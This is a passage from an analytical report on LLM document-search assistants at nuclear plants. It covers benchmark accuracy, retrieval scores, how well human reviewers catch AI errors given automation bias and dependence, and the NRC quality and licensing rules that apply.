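| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 67.0% | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 70.9% |

The top three models' scores are too close to rank. One of the three, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, is an open model that a well-equipped utility could host, so a plant could keep its data in-house without a measurable loss of accuracy on this test.

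The scores probably understate what the leading models know. The models were instructed to answer without reasoning, which is a serious handicap in calculations with several steps. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, in which case a model would lose marks for answering correctly. Llama 3 70B, which itself scored 70.9%, wrote the short-answer questions and some of the true-or-false ones. People then removed incomplete or ambiguous questions, but Yuchi and colleagues do not describe an expert check of every answer.

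The grading is generous in other respects. Guessing gets about half of the true-or-false questions right, so a model that scores 80% may have guessed on 40% of them. Numerical answers count as correct if they are within 15% of the reference, so "82 hours" would be accepted for the question about Unit 2, where the limit is 72 hours.

Yuchi and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini model and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4, so the strongest models available now might do considerably better. The models also had no documents to search, so the results don't show how well any of them would answer from a plant's records.

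*LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* tests something closer to that task because the system had to retrieve evidence. On 38 of the 200 questions (19%), the system's answer was counted as correct even though the evidence it retrieved did not fully support it. A plant that accepts only verifiable answers would have to subtract 19 percentage points from the accuracy score.

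### FERMI and the missing benchmark

Atomic Canyon built its FERMI search models first because the wrong content makes language models hallucinate, its head of engineering, Richard Klafter, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Atomic Canyon (2024) announced that, in a test using questions based on those of real users, the correct result appeared among the first ten about 98% of the time and among the first five about 93%. About one search in 14 therefore left the correct result out of the top five. An assistant that passes only five results to its language model would have to answer without the correct one in those cases, unless it searched again.

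The download page for one of the models, Atomic Canyon's *fermi-1024*, has more detailed scores. They use normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives relevant results more credit the nearer they are to the top. Each result contributes its relevance divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position. nDCG is the total of these contributions divided by the total for a perfect ordering.

In the planner's question about bearings, the relevant passages were in positions 2, 3 and 4. They contribute 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, for a total of 1.56. If they had been in positions 1, 2 and 3, the total would have been 2.13. The nDCG is therefore 1.56/2.13, or 0.73, provided the files contain no other relevant passages.

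The two FERMI models scored 0.74 and 0.72 over the first ten results on FermiBench, Atomic Canyon's set of nuclear search questions. A general search model of the same type scored 0.64. All three scored almost the same on general benchmarks, so the nuclear vocabulary helped with nuclear documents with little loss elsewhere. The FERMI model that scored 0.72 accepts passages twice as long as the other FERMI model does, which halves the number of embeddings a plant has to store.

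FERMI outperforms the general model by 13% to 16% on this measure. That is much less than the 40% improvement Atomic Canyon described to Utility Dive, though the company may have used a different measure or compared FERMI with other products.

Atomic Canyon released the models and its testing software, so outsiders can check the scores, which is more than most vendors in this field allow. But the test is narrow. Atomic Canyon's *Fermi*, a list of the models and data, shows the number 178 beside FermiBench, apparently its number of entries. The published comparison dates from 2024 and includes only one general model. FERMI also learned its vocabulary from public NRC documents, so it may have more trouble with a plant's handwritten notes and local abbreviations.

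The benchmark that Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory agreed to build could fill part of this gap. In September 2025 the American Nuclear Society reported that the partners planned to prepare the data, tasks and measures in six months and release everything under open licences. That would have been around March 2026, but they do not appear to have released the benchmark or any scores. As announced, it would cover systems that search public nuclear documents, but would not test whether a system can distinguish a plant's current procedure from last year's.

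*Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025) describes a test on particle accelerator documents whose design nuclear plants could copy. Two experts wrote 100 questions and linked each to the file containing the answer. The researchers scored the search and the answer separately, so they could tell whether a mistake came from finding the wrong file or misreading the right one. One weakness is that the same language model wrote the answers and graded them. A plant would also need to record which revision of each document was in force, and include some questions whose answers aren't in its files.

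### Law, medicine and government rules

Language models have done better on professional examinations in law and medicine than Gemma did on the NRC's. Hwang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 passed all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and scored near the 90th percentile on a bar examination. GPT-4 was much larger than Gemma and passed the medical examination without special medical training. Legal and medical texts are also plentiful online, while much of the writing on reactor operations is in vendor manuals and utility procedures that the public can't read. Strong results in law and medicine therefore don't guarantee strong results in nuclear work.

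They are also weak evidence of how well models search records, because the models answered from memory. Tests with real documents are more relevant, and their results vary widely. In OpenBioRQ's biomedical research tasks, only 37.4% of citations fully supported the claim. The commercial system that Wang and colleagues built for Chinese government rules scored 97.7 out of 100. The government documents are more like technical specifications, because both exist in many similar versions and only one applies. However, Wang and colleagues designed their system's filters specifically for that problem.

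### What this means for daily use

The evidence supports using these assistants to find documents and screens. In Ontario they did better than manual search on every measure, and a user who lands on the wrong page has a fair chance of noticing.

The figures are too few and too indirect to give an error rate for answers that staff act on directly. Atomic Canyon reports that search finds the right passage in the top five results 93% of the time. Suppose the language model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the right passage (an invented figure) and never without it. About 88% of answers would then be correct, and a site that asks 200 questions a day would get roughly 23 wrong answers a day.

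Those errors would be more common on some questions than on others. Some of the remaining failures in the Ontario pilot involved outdated procedures and screens with nearly identical names. At a plant with two similar units and decades of revisions, questions about equipment limits are likely to run into the same problems, so their error rate could be well above the average for all questions.

A planner can check such an answer and still save time. The median task in Ontario took 5.9 minutes less with the assistant. If a planner saved that much on the question about Unit 2 and then spent two minutes opening the current technical specifications, about two-thirds of the saving would remain. The planner would not keep this saving on the question about the pump's earlier trips, because the only way to check that answer is to search again.

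## Do people catch the errors that remain?

Nuclear plants have long assumed that people make mistakes, so staff check each other's work in several ways. Most of these checks compare the work with a document. If an assistant chose the document, someone also has to check that it is the right one.

### How plants check work now

| Check | What people do | What they usually take for granted |
|---|---|---|
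| Self-checking | A mechanic pauses before each step, compares the equipment with the instruction, acts, and looks at the result | The procedure is right |
| Peer checking | A colleague watches and agrees before the mechanic acts | The procedure they both read is right |
| Independent verification | A second person later confirms the state of the equipment without the first person's help | The document that gives the required state is right |
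| Supervisor review | A supervisor reads the finished work package and approves it | The package cites current and complete sources |

These checks work well against slips such as opening the wrong valve, but less well against a wrong instruction, because everyone involved may rely on the same page.

Training material from the NRC describes a hospital error of this kind from November 1991. A physicist stood in for a colleague at a cancer patient's fifth and final radiation treatment. He picked up another patient's chart beside the console and entered its settings. He and a resident physician then checked that the chart matched the machine's printout, and it did. During the treatment, an observer asked how long it would last. The physician said about a minute and a half, but the physicist said more than 400 seconds. The physician then looked at the chart again and saw that it belonged to another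 patient. The physician caught the error because the treatment time was longer than expected. The formal comparison had missed it because the printout showed settings entered from the same wrong chart. A reviewer at Unit 2 who clicks the link in a work package makes the same kind of comparison.

The NRC's handbook on human reliability, NUREG/CR-1278, estimates how often people fail at such tasks. Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), uses experts' estimates and data from control rooms, bomb-building and chemical plants. In a 1980 draft, the NRC considered inspectors who walk around a plant looking for equipment in the wrong state. It estimated that an inspector who repeats the round within a shift, using a checklist, notices each fault only 90% of the time, because the checking becomes casual. For two people, one reading the list and the other checking, it estimated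 99%. The NRC attributed the gain to more careful use of the list, since it assumed that the two people's judgements depend heavily on each other. It assumed no gain from a second inspector without a checklist, or from initialling each entry instead of ticking it.

Adding people may not help much either. In a 1983 companion to the handbook, the NRC assumed that a crowded control room would do no better in an emergency than three licensed operators, because staff tend to follow the shift supervisor's thinking. The training material includes a 1992 hospital case in which three technologists and a physician all knew a radiation alarm was flashing. They decided it was faulty and reset it, although they had a portable meter they could have used to check. The radiation source stayed in the patient's body for almost four days, and the NRC's medical consultant judged it a probable contributing cause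 of her death.

### Why a cited answer is hard to check

Clicking the link would not show the planner that "seven days" is wrong, because the old handbook page does give that limit. To find the error, the planner has to look up the page's status in the document control system, because an old page may not be marked as out of date. The planner also has to confirm that the limit covers Unit 2 and the equipment now out of service, and read the whole specification in case the answer left out an exception.

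Wrong answers also read as smoothly as right ones, so style is a poor guide to accuracy. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) distinguishes trust, the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. Andreas Bye works at the Halden project in Norway, which studies how people and technology work together in nuclear plants. He notes that users can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. There was a hint of misplaced trust in the Ontario pilot, where users' confidence rose even though reviewers rejected one source in five.

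Many people do not check at all. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an international survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. In another survey, 66% of employees trusted LLM output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. Both surveys covered users or employees in general, so nuclear staff, who learn to check as part of the job, may do better.

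### What happens when people do check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. A planner who has to log in to a second system to open the specification faces the same kind of effort.

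Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of helping people check AI-generated answers. They asked 162 members of the American public to judge 15 answers about three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation from a language model. The instructions to participants described this model as a different AI checking the answer, but the researchers had told it to justify the answer. Even so, the model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong.

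| Measure | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

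The last two rows are estimates worked out from the published averages. With 30% of the answers wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is:

c = 0.5 + (J − A)/0.6

With the AI explanation, people caught about 41% of the wrong answers. That figure is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, where 0.808 is the share of all answers they judged correctly and 0.865 is the share they accepted.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or confidence, so a plant that measured only those would have missed the problem. The explanation led people to accept most answers, right or wrong, so they did well on the right answers but accepted more than half of the wrong ones. It also raised their trust in the AI that had written the answers, though they trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

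Accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. People were about equally accurate with all three aids on short facts, such as where a study took place, but on lists and summaries, people with the whole article were more accurate than people with the AI explanation. A time limit looks like a short fact, but one that depends on the state of several pumps is closer to a summary.

These figures may not apply to plant staff. The participants had little stake in the result, and Irons and colleagues created the wrong answers on purpose. They also excluded responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting information, so the figures cover only people who looked at it. Each article was the right source for its answers, so nobody had to check whether it was out of date.

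*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, which is some reason to leave contradictions visible.

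Experts may be less prone to automation bias than these studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the tasks or stake in them. Three others tested experts on their own kind of work and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found none also tested experts on realistic tasks. This is encouraging for plants, although an expert can spot an implausible diagnosis more easily than notice that a plausible number came from an old page.

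No published experiment appears to have tested whether licensed operators or work planners catch an LLM's errors. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) summarises the closest nuclear experiment, in which 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators trained and passed a qualification test. They made fewer wrong decisions and had a lighter mental workload when software helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. This supports giving staff good tools, but the experiment measured total errors, and a tool can reduce that total even if people miss most of the tool's mistakes.

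### How many wrong answers get through

Suppose that 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong and that a checker misses 10% of the errors. The 5% is an assumption, and the 10% matches the handbook draft's estimate for an inspector on repeated rounds, which is a different task. Of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong and the checker would miss 5 of them, or 0.5% of all answers.

This result holds only if the checker's judgement is independent of the answer. In THERP, two tasks are independent if the chance of failing the second is the same whether or not the first one failed. THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. The checker's miss rate is N (here 10%) at zero dependence and 100% at complete dependence. The usual equation for high dependence gives the midpoint, (1 + N)/2.

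| Dependence of the checker on the answer | Miss rate | Undetected wrong answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 5 |
| High | (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55% | 27.5 |
| Complete | 100% | 50 |

THERP describes how one human action affects another, so applying its equation to a model and a person is only an illustration. The equations may also change, because Yang and Park are revising them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Still, 55% is plausible. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given an AI explanation missed about 59% of the wrong answers, while those given paragraphs from the article missed about 19%. At those rates, about 30 and 10 wrong answers per 1,000 would get through, respectively.

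Plant staff could miss a larger share of errors than the participants did if they see errors less often. The participants met one every few minutes because 30% of the answers were wrong. The handbook draft compares a control room operator to a production-line inspector who seldom sees a bad unit, comes to expect good ones, and so often misses the bad ones.

A second checker helps less than one might expect. Two independent checkers would let through 0.5 wrong answers per 1,000, but if the second, like the first, depended heavily on what came before, about 15 would get through (27.5 × 0.55).

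The NRC's training material also covers a simpler method, SPAR-H, which uses four factors to judge whether two actions are dependent: whether the same crew performs both, whether they are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether new cues appear in between. When a planner reads an answer and clicks its link a minute later, the two actions share the same person, time and place, with hardly any new cues. Opening the current specification separately changes only the cues, but they are the factor that can reveal the error.

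### Is a person in the loop enough?

The industry presents human review as the main safeguard. *Nuclear Industry Use of AI* (Slider and Voelsing, 2025), a presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, describes hundreds of uses across all plant departments, with a "human in the loop" to validate the output and make decisions. PG&E's "copilot" rule follows the same idea. In ANS's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), the nuclear engineer Xingang Zhao also argues that AI should help people make decisions while people keep control.

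Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with automation, questioned this safeguard at the NRC workshop on 24 September 2025 where the industry gave its presentation. Endsley's main objection, in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society slide *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, is that people cannot make up for an AI system's limits when they are "out-of-the-loop". By this Endsley means that people who mostly monitor a system understand the situation less well and are less able to take over. Endsley also writes that AI biases its users' attention and decisions, which leads to further errors.

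In a submission to the US government, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025) argued that more than 40 years of research show that people make new kinds of errors when they have to compensate for such systems. Users are often unaware of these effects, especially when the system is failing, so HFES considers it wrong to hold them accountable for its performance. Who is legally responsible at a plant is a separate question.

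Automation researchers have also described a conundrum in which people become less likely to notice a failure as a system becomes more reliable. As an invented example, suppose a planner asks an assistant five questions a day. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the planner gets a wrong one about every 4 working days. At 1%, that becomes about every 20 working days, and the planner has much less reason to keep checking. If the share of errors the planner misses then rose from 10% to 55%, the share of all answers that are wrong and go unnoticed would rise slightly, from 0.5% to 0.55%, even though the assistant made a fifth as many errors. A plant therefore can't assume that a better assistant makes the whole process safer by the same factor.

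Time pressure makes checking worse. SPAR-H, a method used in plant risk studies, starts with a 1% chance of error for a diagnosis. It raises this to 10% if the time is barely adequate and lowers it to 0.1% if there is extra time. A planner's desk work differs from the actions SPAR-H models, but the size of the adjustment suggests that a check that works on a normal day may fail during an outage, when many jobs are waiting.

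Bye thinks oversight should be easier for maintenance and other work away from the control room, because engineers have more time to consider the consequences. He sees no regulatory concern in using LLMs to search operating experience, since he thinks this only makes the results more useful, but he would treat the same tool differently if it advised operators during live operation. His view of search is reasonable when the tool adds to what engineers would have found anyway, but less convincing when the assistant replies "No earlier failures found" and the engineer stops looking. Bye himself warns that maintenance mistakes can leave hidden faults that appear only when operators need the equipment.

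He also gives a reason not to rely on human review alone for work closer to the reactor. He contrasts AI systems that are right 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where he puts the required failure rate at around one in a million. To bring a 6% error rate down to that level, reviewers would have to miss no more than one error in 60,000. None of the estimates for human inspection in the NRC's draft handbook comes close to that miss rate.

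The industry is right that leaving decisions to people keeps an LLM's mistakes from directly affecting the plant. But a person who decides using only the assistant's page has little chance of catching a mistake in it.

### Which remedies are likely to help?

Showing source text beside the answer has the best evidence. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, it was faster than using the whole article and about as accurate. The software in that experiment chose paragraphs by searching for words from the answer. If a plant's software did the same, a search for "seven days" at Unit 2 would return the same old handbook page and appear to confirm the error. The display should therefore include the document's revision and unit, taken from the document control system, along with the full table and its footnotes. For limits with several conditions, it should open the whole specification.

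An explanation written by the model is a poor substitute. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations increased agreement with the AI whether or not it was right. Irons and colleagues suggest having the model generate arguments for and against an answer, and cite research in which this showed promise but didn't remove overreliance. These arguments might prompt a planner to ask about the steam supply, but they can draw only on what the model has retrieved, so they probably wouldn't reveal that a newer revision exists.

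Software can also make users think for themselves before they accept an answer. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, such methods reduce reliance on wrong answers but don't improve people's ability to rely on right ones, so users may also reject more right answers. At a plant, that is acceptable for questions about safety equipment limits, because a user who rejects a right answer only has to search the records by hand.

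A stricter version keeps the answer hidden from the reviewer. The reviewer finds Unit 2's limit in the current specification, writes it down, and only then compares it with the work package. This removes the main source of dependence, but it uses up much of the time the assistant saved. A plant could limit this check to high-consequence answers. At the Ontario pilot's task times, searching by hand for one answer in ten would raise the average from 8.3 to roughly 9.7 minutes, still about a third less than searching by hand for every answer.

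A plant could also insert known errors and see whether people catch them. Bye suggests something similar as a "wild idea", in which a system would give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. Seeding errors would make mistakes less rare, so people would have more reason to expect them. It would also let the plant measure its own miss rate. If staff missed 6 of 40 seeded errors, the rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 29%. But a false limit on a live screen could end up in a real schedule, so a plant should seed errors in training exercises, or reveal each one before the user can copy it.

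There appear to be no published trials of hidden-answer review or seeded errors with nuclear staff. Both ideas follow from research on dependence and rare errors, but a plant would have to test them itself. Endsley's slide makes the related recommendation to test the person and the AI together as one system.

Training can help people form realistic expectations, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a possible remedy. Irons and colleagues cite a study in which hedging phrases in a model's answers lowered users' trust and improved their accuracy. Examples of errors from the plant's own files, such as an answer for the wrong unit, are probably more useful than general warnings that AI can be wrong. Training works only if the specification is easy to open.

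Plants could also rotate reviewers. The NRC's handbook draft models an inspector without a checklist who has a 90% chance of missing a particular fault on the first day. After a miss, the fault starts to look normal, so the chance of missing it rises to 95% the next day and keeps rising. Over 30 daily rounds, one inspector has a 20% chance of finding the fault. If five inspectors take turns, each has several days between rounds to regain a fresh view, and the chance that at least one finds the fault rises to 92% over the same number of rounds. The rates at which inspectors regain a fresh view are hypothetical, but the point applies to reviewers who see the same assistant's answers every day.

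### Losing the ability to search by hand

All of these checks depend on people who can find the right document without the assistant, as does Trey Lauderdale's argument that workers can "just fall back" on the old way of searching. Experienced planners know where Unit 2's limits are and which old names a pump has had. New staff who start with an assistant may never learn this, and a plant such as Diablo Canyon, which lost staff before its planned closure, has fewer people to teach them.

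Bye asks whether a generation that has only monitored and reviewed will still be able to step in, or even review well. There is little direct evidence on this yet for document search. SPAR-H gives a rough idea of how much inexperience could matter, because it multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 10 for people with little experience or training.

Bye also describes giving his abstract to Copilot and asking it to write the paper, to save time. The draft's main conclusion was that AI redefines the operational boundaries of nuclear plants. He thought about it again, disagreed, and threw the draft away. He could reject it because he had worked on the subject long enough to have his own view.

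Planners need regular practice to keep that kind of judgement. They would get it from the manual searches that a hidden-answer review requires, especially if new staff did some of the searches and went through the results with an experienced planner. A plant could also occasionally switch the assistant off for a day and record which documents people could no longer find.

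## What do nuclear regulators require?

US nuclear rules set almost no requirements for a search tool that is not safety-related, but the plant's many obligations stay the same when staff get their information from software. If a planner schedules a job around a wrong time limit from the assistant and the unit breaches its licence, the NRC can penalise the plant's owner. The NRC would normally have had no reason to examine the assistant beforehand.

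### Which duties apply at Unit 2?

The main quality rules for US plants are the criteria in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which date from 1970. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a July 2026 proposal to rewrite many reactor rules, confirms that safety-related equipment has to meet all 18 criteria. Equipment that is important to safety but not safety-related has to meet quality standards in proportion to its importance. A language model assistant on the office network is in neither group.

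But Appendix B also covers activities that affect safety-related equipment, including purchasing, testing, operating, maintaining and modifying it. Replacing the bearings on an auxiliary feedwater pump is one of these activities, and the planner's work package is part of that job. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* states more generally that how AI is used determines which regulations apply. An AI used as a reference for plant operations may come under different rules from one that ranks maintenance jobs, and one that helps set technical specifications would face additional requirements.

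The same assistant can therefore tell someone where a manual is kept, which hardly concerns the NRC, and a minute later supply a number for work that Appendix B governs. For the pump job, the duties divide like this:

| Duty | The assistant | The planner and the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures (Appendix B, Criterion V) | None, unless a plant procedure covers its use | Do the job by approved written instructions |
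| Document control (Criterion VI) | None, unless it becomes an official way to distribute documents | Work from the current approved revision |
| Corrective action (Criterion XVI) | None, unless it helps rank or close condition reports | Correct the faulty schedule, and find the cause if the problem is significant |
| Records (Criterion XVII) | Its chat logs do not normally count as quality records | Keep the records that show how staff did the work, and be able to find them |
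| Plant changes (section 50.59) | Installing it is rarely a change that the rule covers | Evaluate changes to equipment or procedures described in the safety analysis report |
| Accurate information (section 50.9) | None | Give the NRC complete and accurate information, and keep required records to the same standard |

### Quality assurance

Under Criterion V, a plant can make its own rules for AI binding on staff by putting them in its procedures. If a planning procedure requires planners to take time limits from the current technical specifications, they must do so, and an NRC inspector can check whether they did.

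Using an old handbook page for safety-related work violates Criterion VI, but having the page in the search index may not, because plants keep superseded documents for good reasons. If a plant made the assistant its official way of getting procedures to mechanics, the assistant would be part of document control, and the plant would have to show that the assistant reliably delivers the current revision.

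Software that decides which condition reports in a corrective action programme deserve attention performs part of a task that Criterion XVI requires, and a wrong ranking could delay a repair. At NRC workshops in 2021, Exelon, which then owned the plants that Constellation now runs, presented work on automating its programme.

Chat logs are easier to overlook. The plant has to keep the quality records for the pump job, but it does not have to keep the conversation in which the planner got the number. If the plant deletes the log, an investigator who later finds "seven days" in the work package may have no way to learn that the assistant supplied it.

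### Changes to the plant

Section 50.59 lets a plant change its equipment or procedures without NRC approval if the change does not require new technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria, such as a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. The section covers equipment and procedures described in the final safety analysis report, the plant's main account of its design and why it is safe. Search software rarely appears in that report, so a plant can usually install an assistant after a short screening.

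Fitting identical new bearings is maintenance, not a change under section 50.59. Section 50.65 requires the plant to assess and manage the risk of the job before it starts. A different type of bearing would alter the pump, and engineers would have to check whether section 50.59 requires an evaluation. Neither rule lets the plant extend the 72-hour limit to four days. The limit is part of the licence, so the plant would have to ask the NRC for more time, as Dominion did at Millstone.

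The plant must also keep a written evaluation that gives the reasons for its 50.59 decision. If software such as Nuclearn's helps draft the reasons, engineers should check that the draft cites the current revision of the safety analysis report.

### What the plant tells the NRC

Section 50.9 requires information that a plant gives the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records that the regulations or the licence require the plant to keep, so it covers 50.59 evaluations as well as letters and applications.

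If the four-day job goes ahead and Unit 2 runs past its limit, the plant has to send the NRC an event report, generally within 60 days. The report has to mention similar earlier events that the owner knows of. If an engineer asks the assistant about these, gets "No earlier failures found" and copies that into the report, although the plant's files record five, the report is incomplete. The NRC might treat an honest search error more leniently than a deliberate omission, but the plant would still have to correct the report.

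Duke Energy gave a talk on using AI in licence renewal at the NRC's March 2025 symposium. A missed document matters more in a licence application than in a maintenance search, because the NRC bases its decision on what the plant sends.

### Levels of autonomy

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023 and numbered NUREG-2261, sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to people. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not the NRC's:

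| Level | The NRC's description | Example with plant records |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | No AI in the system or process | An ordinary keyword search |
| 1: Insight | AI assists human decisions in ways that would not affect plant safety, security or control | Finding the right screen in the maintenance software |
| 2: Collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets and carries out each one | Suggesting which part of a failed pump to inspect |
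| 3: Operation | AI decides and acts under human supervision, in ways that could affect them | Issuing work packages unless a person stops it |
| 4: Fully autonomous | AI operates and adapts without human oversight | Planning and releasing all maintenance by itself |

Most searches of plant records are at Level 1, while the troubleshooting assistants belong at Level 2. The answer "72 hours" is harder to place. It suggests Level 1 because it is a fact about the licence, not a recommendation, but Level 1 excludes anything that can affect plant safety, and the answer can do so once the planner puts it into a schedule for safety equipment. A plant would do better to assign levels to uses than to products, and to treat answers about equipment limits as Level 2.

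The NRC expects that systems with higher levels of autonomy may need closer scrutiny. That makes sense for machines that act, but the level of autonomy is a poor guide to how serious a wrong answer could be. An assistant that only reports a time limit has little autonomy, yet if the limit is wrong, a planner who believes it can take a pump out of service for too long.

The plan also distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automated system follows rules that people set in advance, like the circuits that shut down a reactor when a measurement passes a limit. Ontario Power Generation's function-calling system combines the two, because the reviewed database query is automation but the model's choice of query is not.

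None of this is binding, because documents in the NRC's NUREG series cannot create legal requirements. The NRC also calls the levels "notional". Its newer *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* deals with the agency's own use of AI.

### The search for gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. The resulting report, which Nuclear Engineering International credits to the Southwest Research Institute, came out in October 2024. It covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting them. The NRC sums up the finding as a framework that is "generally sufficient", with some areas that may need clearer guidance. (The agency now writes "super intelligence" for AI under an executive order of 29 September 2026, but the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.)

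The report found potential gaps in 71 guides, or at most about one in seven. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, groups them into eight categories:

- manual actions that a guide takes for granted
- special computations
- testing before and during start-up that may leave out AI
- habitability when a plant operates autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting
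- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- other matters, including training and human factors

The list leaves out document control and record-keeping, the duties closest to a search assistant's work. This may be because the existing rule is already clear that staff must use the current revision, however they find it. The first category may still matter. Guidance to review a pump's past failures is based on the assumption that a person reads the reports. If software summarizes them instead, engineers could follow the wording of the guidance without doing the reading that made the review useful.

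The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design in safety systems, and testing computations and predictions. It also recommended studying the work of other federal agencies and running a pilot with AI that the industry is likely to use. The guidance on data quality would help record searches most, because it could cover old revisions and wrong unit labels in the index.

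An NRC working group then compared nine ways to respond. By September 2025 it preferred several forms of guidance, from a desk guide for NRC staff to a single regulatory guide for all AI. Its four least favoured options were revising the guides one by one, relying on existing AI standards, writing new regulations, and changing nothing. In February, Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who later presented this work, had described the regulations as "fairly flexible", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The article also reported that the agency was considering more concise requirements.

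Dennis noted that without guidance both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. A plant that installs a search assistant usually doesn't have to submit an application, so no reviewer can ask for more testing and the plant has to decide for itself how much is enough.

The group suggested starting with particular uses of AI and choosing a suitable form of guidance for each. Argonne and Sandia national laboratories worked with the NRC on a tabletop exercise and presented a draft report in March 2026. The exercise covered machine learning that monitors the condition of equipment rather than document search. The NRC does not appear to have published guidance on search assistants since then.

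### Would the 2026 proposals change these duties?

President Trump ordered a full revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025. The July 2026 proposal is part of that revision, and the public could comment on it until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A July timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 29 December as the final rule's publication date.

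The proposal would add Appendix T, a shorter alternative to Appendix B with 11 criteria and more of the quality terms common in other industries. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, reviewed it in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). According to its letter, Appendix T would be voluntary and open only to repeat plants whose safety equipment matches that of the first plant of their kind. An existing plant such as Unit 2 would presumably stay under Appendix B. Appendix T's software requirements concern design and analysis programs and digital equipment important to safety, so they would not cover an ordinary search assistant.

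The revision to section 50.59 matters more here. It would let plants use calculated risk to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The change would have to raise the frequency of core damage by less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year (one chance in two million), and the plant's total would have to be below 10⁻⁴ a year. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower.

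That could make errors in a search of past failures more important. Suppose Unit 2's owner wants to change a procedure in a way that relies more on the turbine-driven pump. The assistant finds two past failures of the pump, and from these the engineers calculate an increase of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold. The files actually record five failures. If the calculated increase is proportional to the number of failures, the right figure is:

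3 × 10⁻⁷ × 5/2 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁷

That is above the threshold, so this calculation could no longer justify making the change without NRC approval. Real risk models usually combine a plant's own history with industry data, so the effect would be smaller. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also points out that outside experts have reviewed plants' risk models for decades, which reduces the chance of such an error.

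The plant would also have to show that it keeps adequate safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection. The committee found little guidance on how to judge this. NRC staff now check such judgements when a plant asks for a risk-informed licence amendment. Under the proposal, a plant could make some of these judgements itself, so the committee recommends that the NRC audit early cases.

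Another change would let plants alter some calculation methods without NRC review if they run an approved programme for testing their models. How much testing a model needs would depend on its role in a decision and the risk from errors. The committee suggests that the NRC's draft guide for this change explicitly define "modeling and simulation" to cover a range of computational work. Its examples are all calculations or simulations and do not include document search. A plant could still apply the same principle by testing its assistant most thoroughly on questions about safety equipment.

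The NRC proposed a second set of changes in September 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that they would revise the rules for reporting defects and nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. Section 50.9 is not in the published list of main changes. However, its accuracy standard applies only to records that the plant has to keep and information that the plant gives the NRC, so if the NRC requires fewer records, fewer will have to meet that standard.

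### Britain and Canada

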